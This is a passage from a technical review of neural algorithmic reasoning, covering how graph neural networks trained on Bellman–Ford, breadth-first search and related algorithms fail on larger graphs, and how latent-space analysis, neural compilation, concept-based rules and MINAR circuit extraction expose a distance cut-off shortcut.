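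When errors accumulate, the number of steps matters more than the number of nodes. Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms both handle one node at a time and need about 80 steps on an 80-node graph, whereas Bellman–Ford usually needs only a few on random graphs like these. Scores drop by 11.9 points for Dijkstra's algorithm and 11.2 for Bellman–Ford, but the drop for Dijkstra's would be much larger if errors simply grew with the number of steps. Accumulating errors therefore don't explain the drop for Dijkstra's algorithm well, unless the network finds the paths early and then leaves them unchanged. They could still explain the much larger drop for Prim's.

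The set-up in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) tests directly whether errors accumulate. A language model picks one action at a time and an ordinary program carries it out, so the same model can start each step either from the correct state or from the state its own earlier actions produced. A model that does well from correct states and badly from its own has mostly learned the steps, but makes occasional mistakes that it can't recover from. This comparison is harder with a graph network that carries hidden states from step to step, because correcting its hints doesn't correct the hidden states.

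Eccentricity is also the task where values are most likely to fall outside the range seen in training, because the answer itself grows with the graph. PGN, the network that did best on this task, was right on all Erdős–Rényi graphs with up to 800 nodes. Its accuracy on Delaunay graphs was 100 per cent at 80 nodes, 76.9 per cent at 160 and 0 per cent at 800. Distances grow very slowly with size in Erdős–Rényi graphs, but roughly with the square root of the number of nodes in Delaunay graphs, which are flat triangulations. Minder and colleagues suggest that the need for larger numbers may partly explain the weak results on this task. But longer distances also require more steps, so accumulated errors would produce the same pattern. Testing the network on a row of 16 nodes, which has an eccentricity of 15 from its end, would at least show whether the number of nodes matters.

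For shortest paths, scaling the edge weights changes the values the network handles but not the number of steps it takes, so researchers can test the two separately. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) instead builds the separation into the network. Its sorting network moves numbers separately from deciding what to do next, so researchers can trace an error to one or the other.

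Results on breadth-first search suggest that long distances are a likelier main cause of failure on larger graphs than new local surroundings. At 1,600 nodes, GIN predicts the right predecessor for 98.0 per cent of nodes in Erdős–Rényi graphs but only 45.9 per cent in Delaunay graphs. Local surroundings change more in the Erdős–Rényi graphs, where the average degree rises from between 3 and 5 at 16 nodes to between 7 and 15 at 1,600. In Delaunay graphs it always stays below 6. The triangles in Delaunay graphs don't explain the failure either, since GIN scores 100 per cent on those with 16 nodes. Long distances could cause errors through either the number of steps or the values inside the network.

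These causes can also combine. An unfamiliar degree may shift a node's state slightly, and later steps may turn the shift into a wrong answer. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a failure in the state that networks carry between steps, and treats it as an example of the bad solutions that Yehudai and colleagues proved exist. Finding one cause therefore doesn't rule out the others, so it helps to correct for that cause and then repeat the remaining tests.

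An output layer can fail on larger graphs even if the hidden states it receives are correct. In CLRS-30, the model predicts each node's predecessor by scoring all the nodes, so the number of candidates rises from 16 in training to 64 in testing. Training a new output layer on large graphs would show whether the hidden states still contain the answer. But the new layer could learn part of the task by itself, so the test needs a comparison with the same layer trained on the states of an untrained network. Studies of hidden states provide direct evidence on whether the answer is still there.

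Ties matter mainly for the two search tasks. A node two steps from the source may have several neighbours one step away, and any of them is a valid predecessor in breadth-first search. The benchmarks break ties by accepting only the node with the smallest position number. These numbers are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so they are about 1/16 apart in 16-node graphs and about 1/80 apart in 80-node graphs. On the larger graphs, the network has to compare values that are five times as close together as any in 16-node graphs. A network that executes the search correctly but can't distinguish 0.50 from 0.51 would lose points there.

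It is easy to check whether an answer is valid. In breadth-first search, a predecessor is valid if it is a neighbour one step closer to the source. In depth-first search on a connected undirected graph, the predecessors form a valid search tree if every edge outside the tree joins a node to one of its ancestors. Rescoring the network from He and colleagues by validity would show how much of its drop from 70.73 to 36.42 per cent comes from ties. It would barely change the shortest-path scores, because the edge weights are random real numbers and two paths almost never have the same length.

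## Hidden states and execution steps compared with the textbook algorithm

A network's final answers alone don't show which algorithm it runs, so some researchers compare its hidden states and intermediate steps with those of the textbook algorithm.

### Paths through the hidden states

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) trained a network on Bellman–Ford and recorded every node's state after every step. They had simplified an existing architecture until its only nonlinear operation was taking a maximum over neighbours. The simplified network can still compute the minimum that Bellman–Ford needs, because a minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed.

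Each state is a list of 128 numbers. For each graph and step, Mirjanić and colleagues took the largest value of each number across all nodes, so a graph that takes T steps becomes a path of T points in 128-dimensional space. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Three directions captured 96.4 per cent of the variation, compared with 2.3 per cent if the variation had been spread evenly across all 128.

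Most of that variation is movement that all graphs share from step to step. When each graph's whole path counted as one point, three directions captured 63.5 per cent of the variation. Combining the nodes also discards which state belongs to which node, so the plots can't show whether any particular node has the right distance.

The researchers also changed edge weights to alter the distances but none of the algorithm's choices. They gave each node v a number h(v) and replaced each weight w(u,v) with w(u,v) + h(u) − h(v). Along any path from the source, the numbers of the nodes in between cancel out, so the lengths of all paths to the same node change by the same amount and the shortest path stays the shortest. In the four-node graph, if h is 1 at b and 0 elsewhere, the weight of the edge from s to b falls from 5 to 4, that of the edge from a to b falls from 1 to 0, and that of the edge from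 b to c rises from 2 to 3. The distance of b falls from 3 to 2, but its predecessor is still a.

Graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters. This could mean that the network represents how the algorithm runs, but the graphs in a cluster also have the same edges, so many networks would represent them similarly.

Changing the states gave stronger evidence. The states in each cluster varied mainly in one direction. Noise in a random direction barely changed the network's accuracy (93.2 per cent, against 93.6 without noise), but noise in the cluster's main direction lowered it to 88.6, and removing that direction lowered it to 63.5. The network's answers therefore depend on this direction, as we would expect if it encodes the distances the network needs to compare paths.

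The hidden states changed a lot in the first few steps and hardly at all from about the fifth step on. Bellman–Ford also converges, but the network only approximates this. Running the network for more steps than the algorithm needs made it less accurate.

Stopping early did more damage, which Mirjanić and colleagues take as a sign that the network reaches each node at the same step as Bellman–Ford. The fewest-edges rule would also fail if stopped early, but it couldn't reach 93 per cent. In the study's random graphs with p = 0.5, about half of all nodes have a direct edge from the source, with an average weight of 0.5, while the average shortest distance is only 0.15. The rule would choose the direct edge at all of those nodes and usually be wrong.

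### Near-ties and long distances

Mirjanić and colleagues compared the network's answers with those of three faulty versions of Bellman–Ford to find out what it had learned instead of the exact algorithm. Greedy-Ford compares only the weights of the last edges, Decay-Ford multiplies distances by a constant, and Noisy-Ford adds a little noise to them. The network's answers were closest to the real algorithm's and far from Greedy-Ford's. They were also close to Decay-Ford's and Noisy-Ford's, so the comparison gives less evidence about whether the network has a small scaling error or noisy distances.

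For almost every node where the network chose the wrong predecessor, it had chosen the right one at an earlier step. Only about 1 per cent of nodes never had the right predecessor. Bellman–Ford, by contrast, never abandons a distance once it is correct. In one ten-node example, after four steps the network had the right predecessor for every node it had reached. It needed a fifth step to reach the last node, and in that step it changed three other predecessors to wrong ones. In each case, the predicted distances of the two competing paths were within 0.1 of each other.

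Mirjanić and colleagues suggest that maximum aggregation causes these confusions during training. Only the largest message affects the output, so training corrects only that message. If a wrong message is largest by a small margin, the network may never learn that the second-largest was better.

The other failure concerned long distances. When the researchers lowered p from 0.5 to 0.25 in the test graphs, the average distance rose from 0.15 to 1.1 and accuracy fell from 93 to 87 per cent. Halving p should only about double the distances in graphs of the same size, so something else may have changed. But scaling down the edge weights restored accuracy, which suggests that the size of the values caused the failure. Every prediction was wrong for nodes with a predicted distance above 1.5.

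### Two repairs and their effect on the scores

To handle near-ties, Mirjanić and colleagues replaced the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that gives the largest messages much more weight. How much more depends on a temperature, which they set to 0.01. At that temperature, messages of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50 get weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. The result, 0.998, is almost the maximum, but training can also adjust the second-largest message. To handle long distances, they used processor decay, which multiplies all states by 0.9 after each step to keep them closer to the range seen in training.

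They tested both changes on the 30 tasks of CLRS-30 with Triplet-GMPNN, a stronger network. The averages in the table come from the individual task scores they report.

| Version | Bellman–Ford (%) | Average over 30 tasks (%) | Tasks with a higher score than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 68.0 | – |
| Softmax | 98.8 | 67.3 | 15 |
| Decay | 84.5 | 63.0 | 10 |
| Both | 99.0 | 65.5 | 11 |

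The average score fell in all three modified versions. Mirjanić and colleagues describe the results as an improvement on the majority of tasks, because one of the three had the best score on 19 of them. But if the changes had no effect, one of the three would beat the original on about three quarters of the tasks, or 22 or 23. In a simpler message-passing network, the changes raised the average from 60.9 per cent to at most 61.9.

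The repairs worked better on the failures that had prompted them. On the sparser graphs where accuracy had fallen to 87 per cent, softmax raised it to 96.5 per cent. But the unmodified Triplet-GMPNN already handled long distances well, so the diagnosis may be right for the simplified network but of little use for a better one. Yu and colleagues later reported a much higher CLRS-30 average, but they used a different architecture.

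More recent studies start from a particular algorithm and test whether a network contains it. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) does this for transformers that add one to a binary number. Theory prescribes three operations for the task, and the study found each one in its own part of the hidden states. Searches for deliberately wrong operations did no better than chance, so the method doesn't just find whatever the researcher is looking for. Deciding what counts as a match remains difficult. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and studies the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation.

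### Bellman–Ford written into the weights

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compare trained networks with a reference network that executes the algorithm exactly. They derive the reference network's weights from the algorithm instead of training them, a method they call neural compilation. Their networks are graph attention networks, in which each node takes an average of its neighbours' messages, using attention weights computed by a softmax. If one neighbour gets nearly all the attention, the node in effect copies that neighbour's message.

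The compiled Bellman–Ford network gives each node a state of four numbers: its distance, a 1 if a path has reached it, its predecessor's position number and its own position number. In the four-node graph, s, a, b and c could have position numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The state of b is then (5, 1, 0, 0.5) after one step and (3, 1, 0.25, 0.5) after two.

Large negative weights on the distances make the softmax pick the smallest total. In the second step, b compares 0 + 5 through s with 2 + 1 through a, and attends to a. Neighbours that no path has reached get no attention, and a node with no reached neighbours attends to itself, which preserves its state. About 500 parameters are enough for the whole network. The compiled network for breadth-first search is similar but has no distances. Instead, each node attends to the reached neighbour with the lowest position number.

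Saldyt and Kambhampati measured how faithful a trained network is to the algorithm in two ways. Trace accuracy compares the intermediate values the network predicts with the algorithm's values at each step, and attention accuracy compares its attention with that of the compiled network. They trained at least 128 networks per algorithm on the CLRS-30 data for the main comparison, and trained others without the intermediate steps. They scored the networks on graphs larger than those in training.

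| Algorithm | Average score with steps (%) | Best network with steps (%) | Average score without steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

Networks for all three algorithms scored about 99 per cent on graphs of the sizes used in training, so the 87 per cent for Bellman–Ford on larger graphs is a real drop. The Bellman–Ford networks also departed from the algorithm in their intermediate steps. They predicted the steps well only early on, and their attention slightly resembled the compiled version's at first and then diverged. The same was true for breadth-first search, even though its final answers were often nearly perfect.

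Part of the gap for Bellman–Ford comes from the architecture. A standard graph attention network uses edge weights to compute the attention but doesn't include them in the messages, so it has no natural place to add up a distance. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that trained networks may pass this information through the attention, or leave the calculation to the output layers, which receive the edge weights again. When they added edge weights to the messages, the average score rose to 90.7 per cent, while the best network improved only from 92.2 to 92.7 per cent.

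Suppose a network computes the right distances but no predecessors until the last step, when the output layers find them. In the four-node graph, the final distances are 0, 2, 3 and 5, and the output layers can find b's predecessor by checking which neighbour's distance plus edge weight equals 3. Such a network would do badly on the intermediate predecessors but still get the final ones right on graphs of any size.

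Matching steps can be misleading too. The reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found could mark the same nodes as breadth-first search after every step, as long as all distances stay below the shortcut's cut-off, so comparing the steps would not distinguish the two.

Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between faithfulness and final scores, which is the most relevant result for predicting failures. A network that follows the textbook algorithm more closely is not reliably better on larger graphs, so neither measure alone would help much in choosing which of two trained networks to trust. Other measures might do better, because intermediate values pass through their own output layers and, as the researchers point out, an error there doesn't mean that the information is missing from the hidden states.

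The study does show that a correct solution can be hard to find by training even when the architecture can represent it. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 1,024 networks with four-number states, the same state size as the compiled network. The best network with the standard architecture scored 59 per cent on Bellman–Ford, and the best with their modified architecture scored 89 per cent. When they continued training from compiled weights, the average score fell from 100 per cent to just over 80, and scores varied widely between runs.

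They attribute the low scores on depth-first search to its sequential nature, since training seems to favour algorithms that can do many steps in parallel. To rule out simpler explanations, they gave breadth-first search longer traces and depth-first search simpler ones, but breadth-first search still scored about 93 per cent and depth-first search about 12 per cent. But these controls leave the benchmark's strict tie-breaking unchanged, and a different choice early in the search can change much of the resulting tree.

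### Rules over concepts chosen in advance

An earlier approach made part of the network readable by design. In *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict a few yes-or-no properties of each node or edge, called concepts, and to compute its output only from those predictions. The researchers chose the concepts and supplied their correct values during training. For breadth-first search, the concepts were whether a node has been visited and whether it has a visited neighbour. A separate program then turned the last part of the trained network into a logical formula.

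The formulas closely match the textbook algorithms. For breadth-first search, a node becomes visited if it has a visited neighbour, and the search continues while any unvisited node has a visited neighbour. Kruskal's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree by going through the edges from lightest to heaviest and adding each one that joins two separate parts. The extracted rule adds an edge if the algorithm has already considered all lighter edges and the edge's ends are in different parts. In the third task, nodes take turns choosing the first colour that none of their neighbours has.

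Georgiev and colleagues tested the formulas on larger graphs by applying them to the concepts the network predicted. Accuracy was close to perfect for breadth-first search. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers for the other two tasks.

| Task | Nodes in training | 20 nodes (%) | 50 nodes (%) | 100 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 20 | 99.69 | 99.16 | 99.08 |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 8 | 93.70 | 91.92 | 91.15 |

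The colouring test is easier than the graph sizes suggest, because every node has exactly five neighbours in all the graphs. Kruskal's algorithm is more instructive, because about 9 per cent of the final answers were wrong at 100 nodes even though the extracted rule implies a correct tree at every size. The rule is right, but it depends on concepts that the network sometimes gets wrong, and it does not show when this happens.

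The concepts help locate errors. In the colouring task, drops in accuracy coincided with mistakes about which nodes to colour next. When Georgiev and colleagues trained a version that was always given the correct nodes to colour next, it predicted the other concepts almost perfectly.

A formula over concepts can also hide a shortcut. The network uses message passing to compute whether a node has a visited neighbour, and the formula is the same however it does this. It could check the neighbours, or it could use a cut-off on distances, as the network from He and colleagues does. Each node's hidden state also bypasses the concepts and carries over to the next step, so the formula doesn't describe all the information the network keeps.

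The method can't handle shortest paths, because its formulas contain only true-or-false statements and no arithmetic. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) extends the approach to classifying graphs such as molecules and social networks, which has no textbook algorithm to compare with.

### Failures observed first and explained later

None of these studies predicted a failure on particular graphs before observing it. Mirjanić and colleagues came closest when they rescaled the edge weights and accuracy recovered, but they were testing an explanation for errors they had already seen. Saldyt and Kambhampati's hypothesis implies that depth-first search should be harder to learn than breadth-first search, but low scores on depth-first search were already known from CLRS-30. Someone predicting from the rules that Georgiev and colleagues extracted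 would have expected no failures.

The findings about long distances would still support a forecast of the network's errors. After adding decay to their simplified network, Mirjanić and colleagues found that it was right about almost all nodes with a predicted distance below 1 and wrong about almost all those above 1.2. They found this boundary using graphs with known answers. On new graphs, a researcher could compute the true distances with Bellman–Ford, list the nodes well beyond the boundary and predict that the network will get them wrong.

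Such a forecast would depend on a graph's density as well as its size. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with p fixed, distances get shorter as the graph grows, because there are more light edges to choose from. Errors from long distances should therefore become rarer on larger graphs of this kind, and a small sparse graph could be harder than a large dense one. But near-ties may become more common, since each node has more candidate paths, so the forecast for total accuracy is less clear. Researchers would also need to measure the boundary again for each network.

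## Circuits extracted from trained graph networks

Circuit extraction searches a trained network's connections for the few that produce its answers. It doesn't start from a guess about what the network ought to be doing, as comparing the network's steps with a textbook algorithm does. MINAR (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning), a circuit extraction method built by He and colleagues, is to their knowledge the first automated circuit search on graph networks.

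MINAR works with individual neurons. Circuits in language models are usually coarser, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines them so that a single part can be a whole attention layer. A circuit made of neurons and weights is easier to turn into a formula, which a researcher can use to calculate what the network will do on an untested graph.

### Scoring the connections

Ablating the connections one at a time would take one run per connection, and even the small shortest-path network in this study has 18,240. MINAR instead estimates the effect of each ablation using attribution patching, a technique from research on language models.

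The technique needs pairs of inputs, each made up of an ordinary graph and a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges but different numbers on them. To make the corrupted copies for shortest paths, He and colleagues set every edge weight to 0 and swapped the starting distances, so that the source starts at 1,000 (which stands for infinity) and all other nodes start at 0. On the four-node graph used earlier, two exact steps of Bellman–Ford give 0, 2, 3 and 7 for s, a, b and c on the ordinary input, and 0 everywhere on the corrupted one. The technique then searches for the connections that cause this difference.

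A connection's score is the change in the sending neuron's value between the two inputs, multiplied by a gradient. The gradient measures how fast the difference between the outputs changes with the receiving neuron's value. If the sending neuron's value goes from 5 to 0 and the gradient is 0.4, the score is −2. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to compute the scores of all connections.

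Gradient-based estimates can be wrong when a network contains ReLU units. Suppose a value x affects the output through max(0, x − 2), and x is 1 on the ordinary input and 5 on the corrupted one. The output changes by 3, but the gradient at x = 1 is 0, so the estimated change is also 0. He and colleagues therefore also use a version that averages the gradient over 20 inputs spaced between the corrupted one and the ordinary one. The average gradient here is 0.7, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 4, gives an estimate of 2.8.

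In a graph network, all nodes of the input graph share the same neurons, so each neuron has 200 values on a graph with 200 nodes. MINAR averages a connection's score over the nodes, then over all the graphs, and takes the absolute value at the end.

### Building and testing a circuit

MINAR takes the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit and adds the path through it, from an input of the network to an output, that has the highest total score. It repeats this for a chosen number of picks. The resulting circuit can always run by itself as a small network, whereas keeping only the highest-scoring connections often leaves disconnected pieces that can't.

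A circuit is sufficient if it performs like the whole network on its own, and necessary if the network fails without it. A circuit can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, if a network computes the same thing in two separate places, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary.

### Ten connections for Bellman–Ford

He and colleagues first applied MINAR to a two-layer network with minimum aggregation, trained on two steps of Bellman–Ford with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes. The 300 test graphs had up to 200 nodes and included short cycles, complete graphs, trees, and Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.5.

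MINAR found a circuit of 10 connections, as the theorem of Nerem and colleagues predicts. In each layer, a neighbour's distance and the edge weight each have one connection to the same neuron, which adds them. A third connection leads to the minimum over the neighbours, and two more carry the result through the update function. Three picks are enough to assemble the whole circuit, because the path from a node's distance contains eight connections and the two edge-weight inputs add one each.

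On the test graphs, the circuit had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the whole network's 0.0578. The remaining 18,230 connections alone had an error of about 21,871.

That last figure is the error |1 − correct distance / predicted distance|, summed over the nodes within two edges of the source and averaged over the graphs. A prediction that is too large adds less than 1 per node, however large it is, so an error in the thousands means that the network without its circuit predicts distances close to 0 at some nodes. For example, a correct distance of 2 and a prediction of 0.0001 give an error of 19,999.

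The result is a weaker test of attribution than it may seem. He and colleagues also ranked the connections by the size of their weights alone and found the same ten. The penalty had already shrunk nearly all the other weights, so almost any sensible ranking would have found them.

He and colleagues computed the attribution scores on the test graphs, so their circuit is an explanation after the fact. But ranking by weight size uses no graphs, so a researcher could have found the same circuit before anyone ran the test.

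The test graphs were also much larger than the training graphs, but no deeper. In a complete graph every node is one edge from the source, and in a random graph with 200 nodes and p = 0.5 practically every node is within two edges. The test therefore shows that the circuit works with many neighbours, but not whether it can carry out a third step.

### Pruning after the test error has levelled off

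The Bellman–Ford network's test error was low after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), almost as soon as it had fitted the training graphs. It therefore did not show grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after fitting its training data. But the ten connections of the final circuit did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. He and colleagues extracted circuits from earlier stages of training to see what the network was using before then.

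| Stage of training | Connections in the circuit | Test error of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| Epoch 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

The penalty kept removing connections even though the test error could barely improve further. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had described leftover circuits in networks that classify strings of brackets, and those circuits follow rules that fail on new data. The extra connections here instead belonged to a larger version of a circuit that already worked, since the ten connections that remained at the end were not enough on their own at epoch 1,000.

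Someone who wants to forecast failures should therefore keep training with the penalty after the test error stops falling. The networks at epochs 1,000 and 3,000 do about equally well on the test, but the later one has 10 connections instead of 73, which makes its rule much easier to read. He and colleagues draw a similar lesson for compressing large networks into small ones.

### A minimum built from ReLU units

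In an earlier version of the experiment, the graphs had no edges from nodes to themselves. The minimum over neighbours then left out a node's own old distance, and the update function had to make that comparison. MINAR extracted a circuit of 17 connections, and He and colleagues worked out from its weights how the first layer does it:

min(neighbour, own) = neighbour − max(0, neighbour − own).

If the value from the best neighbour is 7 and the node's own value is 5, the node computes 7 − 2 = 5. If the neighbour's value is 5 and the node's own is 7, it computes 5 − 0 = 5.

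The trained weights only approximate this formula. The relevant neuron compares 0.5905 times the neighbour's offer with 0.6102 times the node's own distance, which gives the node's own distance about 3.3 per cent too much weight. If the later weights cancel as they should, a node that should keep a distance of 100 could end up with 103.3.

The flaw should do no harm on an ordinary run of Bellman–Ford. After the first step, a node other than the source never needs its own old distance, because the neighbour that supplied it still offers one at least as low. In the four-node graph, a gets its distance of 2 from s in the first step, and s offers 2 again in every later step. Only the source has to keep its own value, which is 0, and 3.3 per cent of 0 is 0. He and colleagues don't discuss this flaw, but it illustrates that finding an inexact operation in the weights isn't enough to predict a failure.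 One also has to know whether any input will make the inexactness cause an error.

This version pruned even later. A small circuit appeared early in training, with 20 connections at epoch 10,000, but the final 17 did not work on their own until around epoch 18,000.

### A distance cut-off in place of a search

He and colleagues also applied MINAR to the network they had trained on shortest paths and reachability together. This network uses a shortcut for reachability, checking whether its own distance estimate is small enough. Each node starts with two numbers, its distance and a bit that is 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere, and the network has one output for each task. Because the network has two layers, a node counts as reachable if it is within two edges of the source.

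It scored perfectly on reachability on the test graphs, where calling every node reachable would score about 0.82. Its distances were also good, with an error of 0.0519.

This time MINAR found 11 connections out of 18,432, and they were almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The addition is a single connection from the last hidden neuron to the reachability output. If h is the value of that neuron, which represents the node's distance, the output is

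−0.2927 h + 2.6463,

and a positive output means "reachable". When He and colleagues removed the circuit, the network called every node reachable.

Repeating the training from four other random starting points produced circuits that used different neurons each time but worked the same way, so the shortcut was not an accident of one run.

The penalty on weights helps explain why the network learns the shortcut instead of a separate search. A separate search would need its own chain of at least eight connections through both layers, while the shortcut adds one connection to a calculation the network needs anyway. The penalty therefore favours a wrong rule here, although it helps to exclude wrong rules for shortest paths alone.

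Unreached nodes keep the value 1,000, and every real distance has to be lower than that, so a cut-off at 999 would be right on practically every graph the set-up allows. But any cut-off between the largest training distance and 1,000 separates the training nodes perfectly, so nothing in training favors one as high as 999.

### Where the shortcut should fail

The formula's output reaches the cut-off of 0 when h = 2.6463/0.2927, or about 9.04. A reachable node whose path is heavy enough to push h above 9.04 should therefore come out as unreachable, even if it is right next to the source. This is an inference from the published weights, and He and colleagues do not report testing it.

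If h equals the distance, the four-node graph is enough to show the failure. All nodes are reachable within two edges. The table uses the two-step distances, first with the original weights and then with all weights doubled.

| Node | Distance | Output | Distance with doubled weights | Output with doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| a | 2 | 2.06 | 4 | 1.48 |
| b | 3 | 1.77 | 6 | 0.89 |
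| c | 7 | 0.60 | 14 | −1.45 |

Doubling the weights doesn't change which nodes are reachable, but c now gets a negative output. Multiplying the weights by five should make a and b fail as well.

The scale of h is uncertain. The first layer may multiply distances by a constant that the second layer undoes, as in the network of Nerem and colleagues. If h is half the distance, the cut-off lies at a distance of about 18. He and colleagues do not state the constant in their text, but anyone with the trained network could calculate it from the connection that turns h into the distance output.

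The data still limit the cut-off. The heaviest of the designed training paths has a total weight of 4 + 5 = 9. If the network classifies its end node correctly, the cut-off is above 9. Unreached nodes have the value 1,000, and the network classifies those correctly, so the cut-off is below 1,000. Whatever the constant, some range of possible distances below 1,000 should produce wrong answers.

If h equalled the distance, as the closeness of 9.04 to 9 might suggest, a node at distance 9 would get an output of only 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 50.3 per cent. The training loss strongly penalises such a narrow margin, so the constant may well be smaller and the cut-off higher.

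The formula also describes the circuit, and the whole network may deviate from it slightly. On its own, the circuit classified 98.31 per cent of the test nodes correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the whole network, so the thousands of small weights outside the circuit evidently affect some answers. The nodes the circuit misclassified could be reachable ones just beyond the cut-off, which would already confirm part of the forecast, but He and colleagues don't report which nodes they are.

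### Why 200 nodes did not reveal it

He and colleagues say the test set's edge weights were "randomly generated" but give no range. The perfect score implies that few or no reachable test nodes lay beyond the whole network's cut-off. If the weights were between 0 and 1, no two-edge path could weigh more than 2, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

Even with heavier edges, large complete graphs would have hidden the cut-off better than small ones. Suppose the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and h equals the distance. With five nodes, the average two-step distance from the source is about 4.0, and about 2 per cent of nodes lie beyond 9.04. With 200 nodes, 198 different two-edge routes lead to each node, and at least one nearly always has a low total weight. The average distance falls to about 0.84 and practically no node lies beyond the cut-off, so adding nodes would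 have made the test easier for this network.

A network can therefore be highly accurate on much larger graphs and still have learned a rule that fails on a graph with two nodes and one heavy edge. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* warns that graph networks easily overfit to the characteristics of their training inputs, and here the test graphs had edge weights similar to those in training. Examining the circuit shows that edge weight is the property to change in a test, and roughly how far to change it.

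It also suggests ways to check the explanation as well as the failure. Heavy edges could disrupt a real search too, so failing on them wouldn't be enough to confirm the explanation. A researcher could instead erase the bit that marks the source for the reachability task and leave the starting distances unchanged. A network running a real search would then find nothing reachable, but this network's answers should hardly change, because its circuit doesn't use that bit.

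Another check is to lower the number that stands for infinity. On a graph whose weights add up to less than 8, Bellman–Ford works just as well if unreached nodes start at 8 instead of 1,000. But if h equals the distance, an unreached node then gets an output of 0.30, and we would expect the network to misclassify it as reachable. A smaller constant would make this error more certain. Heavy edges should cause the opposite error, making the network classify reachable nodes as unreachable.

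### Seven tasks in one network

These two networks are unusually sparse, partly because of the training penalty. He and colleagues also applied MINAR to the denser network they had trained on seven CLRS-30 tasks. The part that all tasks share has 99,712 connections. An earlier workshop version of the study, from 2025, covered only the two small networks.

No theorem gives the right circuit for this network, so He and colleagues judged circuits by how well they reproduce the network's answers. Their score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is high only if both are high. If removing a circuit changes 90 per cent of the answers (necessity) and the circuit alone preserves 90 per cent (sufficiency), the score is 0.9. If it preserves only 20 per cent, the score drops to about 0.33.

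For most tasks, methods that use gradients found better circuits than ranking connections by weight size. The best method was often the simplest gradient method, which scores a connection by how fast the output difference changes with its weight. On the Bellman–Ford network, this method was the only one to miss the ten-connection circuit, and it needed 12. How well a method does on a sparse network with a known circuit is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a dense one.

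He and colleagues then measured the overlap between circuits for different tasks by dividing the total absolute weight of the connections two circuits share by the total for all connections in either. With 500 picks, each circuit contained less than 1 per cent of the network. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman–Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. In the textbook, the first three algorithms use edge weights, and those for articulation points and bridges build on depth-first search. He and colleagues suggest that this sharing may explain why training on related tasks together can help with each.

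The overlap between circuits is stronger evidence that the tasks share inputs than that the network uses similar algorithms for them. Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms both need the edge weights and the source, so their circuits would share the connections that bring in this information even if the network then processed it differently for each task. A faithful circuit for depth-first search reproduces the network's behavior on that task, which is mostly wrong on larger graphs.

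### What attribution can miss in a dense network

None of the seven circuits comes with a formula like the one for reachability. A circuit narrows down where the computation happens, but with hundreds of connections it is too large to work through by hand. For now, the forecasts that MINAR supports come from the sparse networks.

The corrupted inputs also limit what the scores measure. For the seven tasks, He and colleagues set the input features to zero and kept the edges. For articulation points and bridges, the only features are numbers labeling the nodes' positions, and the correct answer depends only on the edges. Zeroing the features therefore doesn't change the correct answer, and the scores show which connections respond to the position numbers. He and colleagues mention changing the graph's structure as an alternative for these tasks.

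They also computed these scores on 16-node graphs. A connection that matters only on 80-node graphs, perhaps because it responds to high degrees, would get a low score even though it could cause failures there.

MINAR can also miss connections because it averages scores before taking the absolute value. A connection that scores +2 on half the nodes and −2 on the other half averages 0, and ranks below one that scores 0.1 everywhere. MINAR probably also misses connections under maximum aggregation, since the gradient passes only through the neighbour with the largest message. When a connection keeps a wrong neighbour's message too small to be selected, that effect adds nothing to its score at that input. Averaging over 20 intermediate inputs helps only if a different neighbour has the largest message at some of them.

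Work on language models has found a related problem. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that when the circuit has to be very small, attribution patching drops components that work together. Its framework uses attribution only to make a generous first selection, then removes connections from it with a separate pruning method.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the more general concern that most circuit searches offer no guarantee and that small changes to the input can make a circuit disagree with the network. It uses verification methods, which prove statements about a network mathematically, to find circuits that agree with the network over a continuous region of inputs. For the reachability network, the region might be all edge weights from 0 to 50 on a given small graph. With such a proof, a researcher could apply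 the circuit's formula to the whole network in that region without worrying about the small weights outside the circuit.

### Other circuit work on graphs

He and colleagues have repeated the MINAR experiments themselves, but no independent group appears to have published a replication yet. Mishne (2026), one of the co-authors, presented the findings on pruning and shared circuits in a September talk, *From Explanations to Mechanisms*.

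In *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) studied a transformer that receives a graph as a sequence of nodes and edges. They inspected attention patterns by hand, patched activations and trained probes on the hidden states, and identified circuits for classifying a node's degree, detecting nodes that lie on rings and predicting shortest-path distances. Attention heads came to specialise in particular tasks when training included graphs with their nodes in shuffled order.

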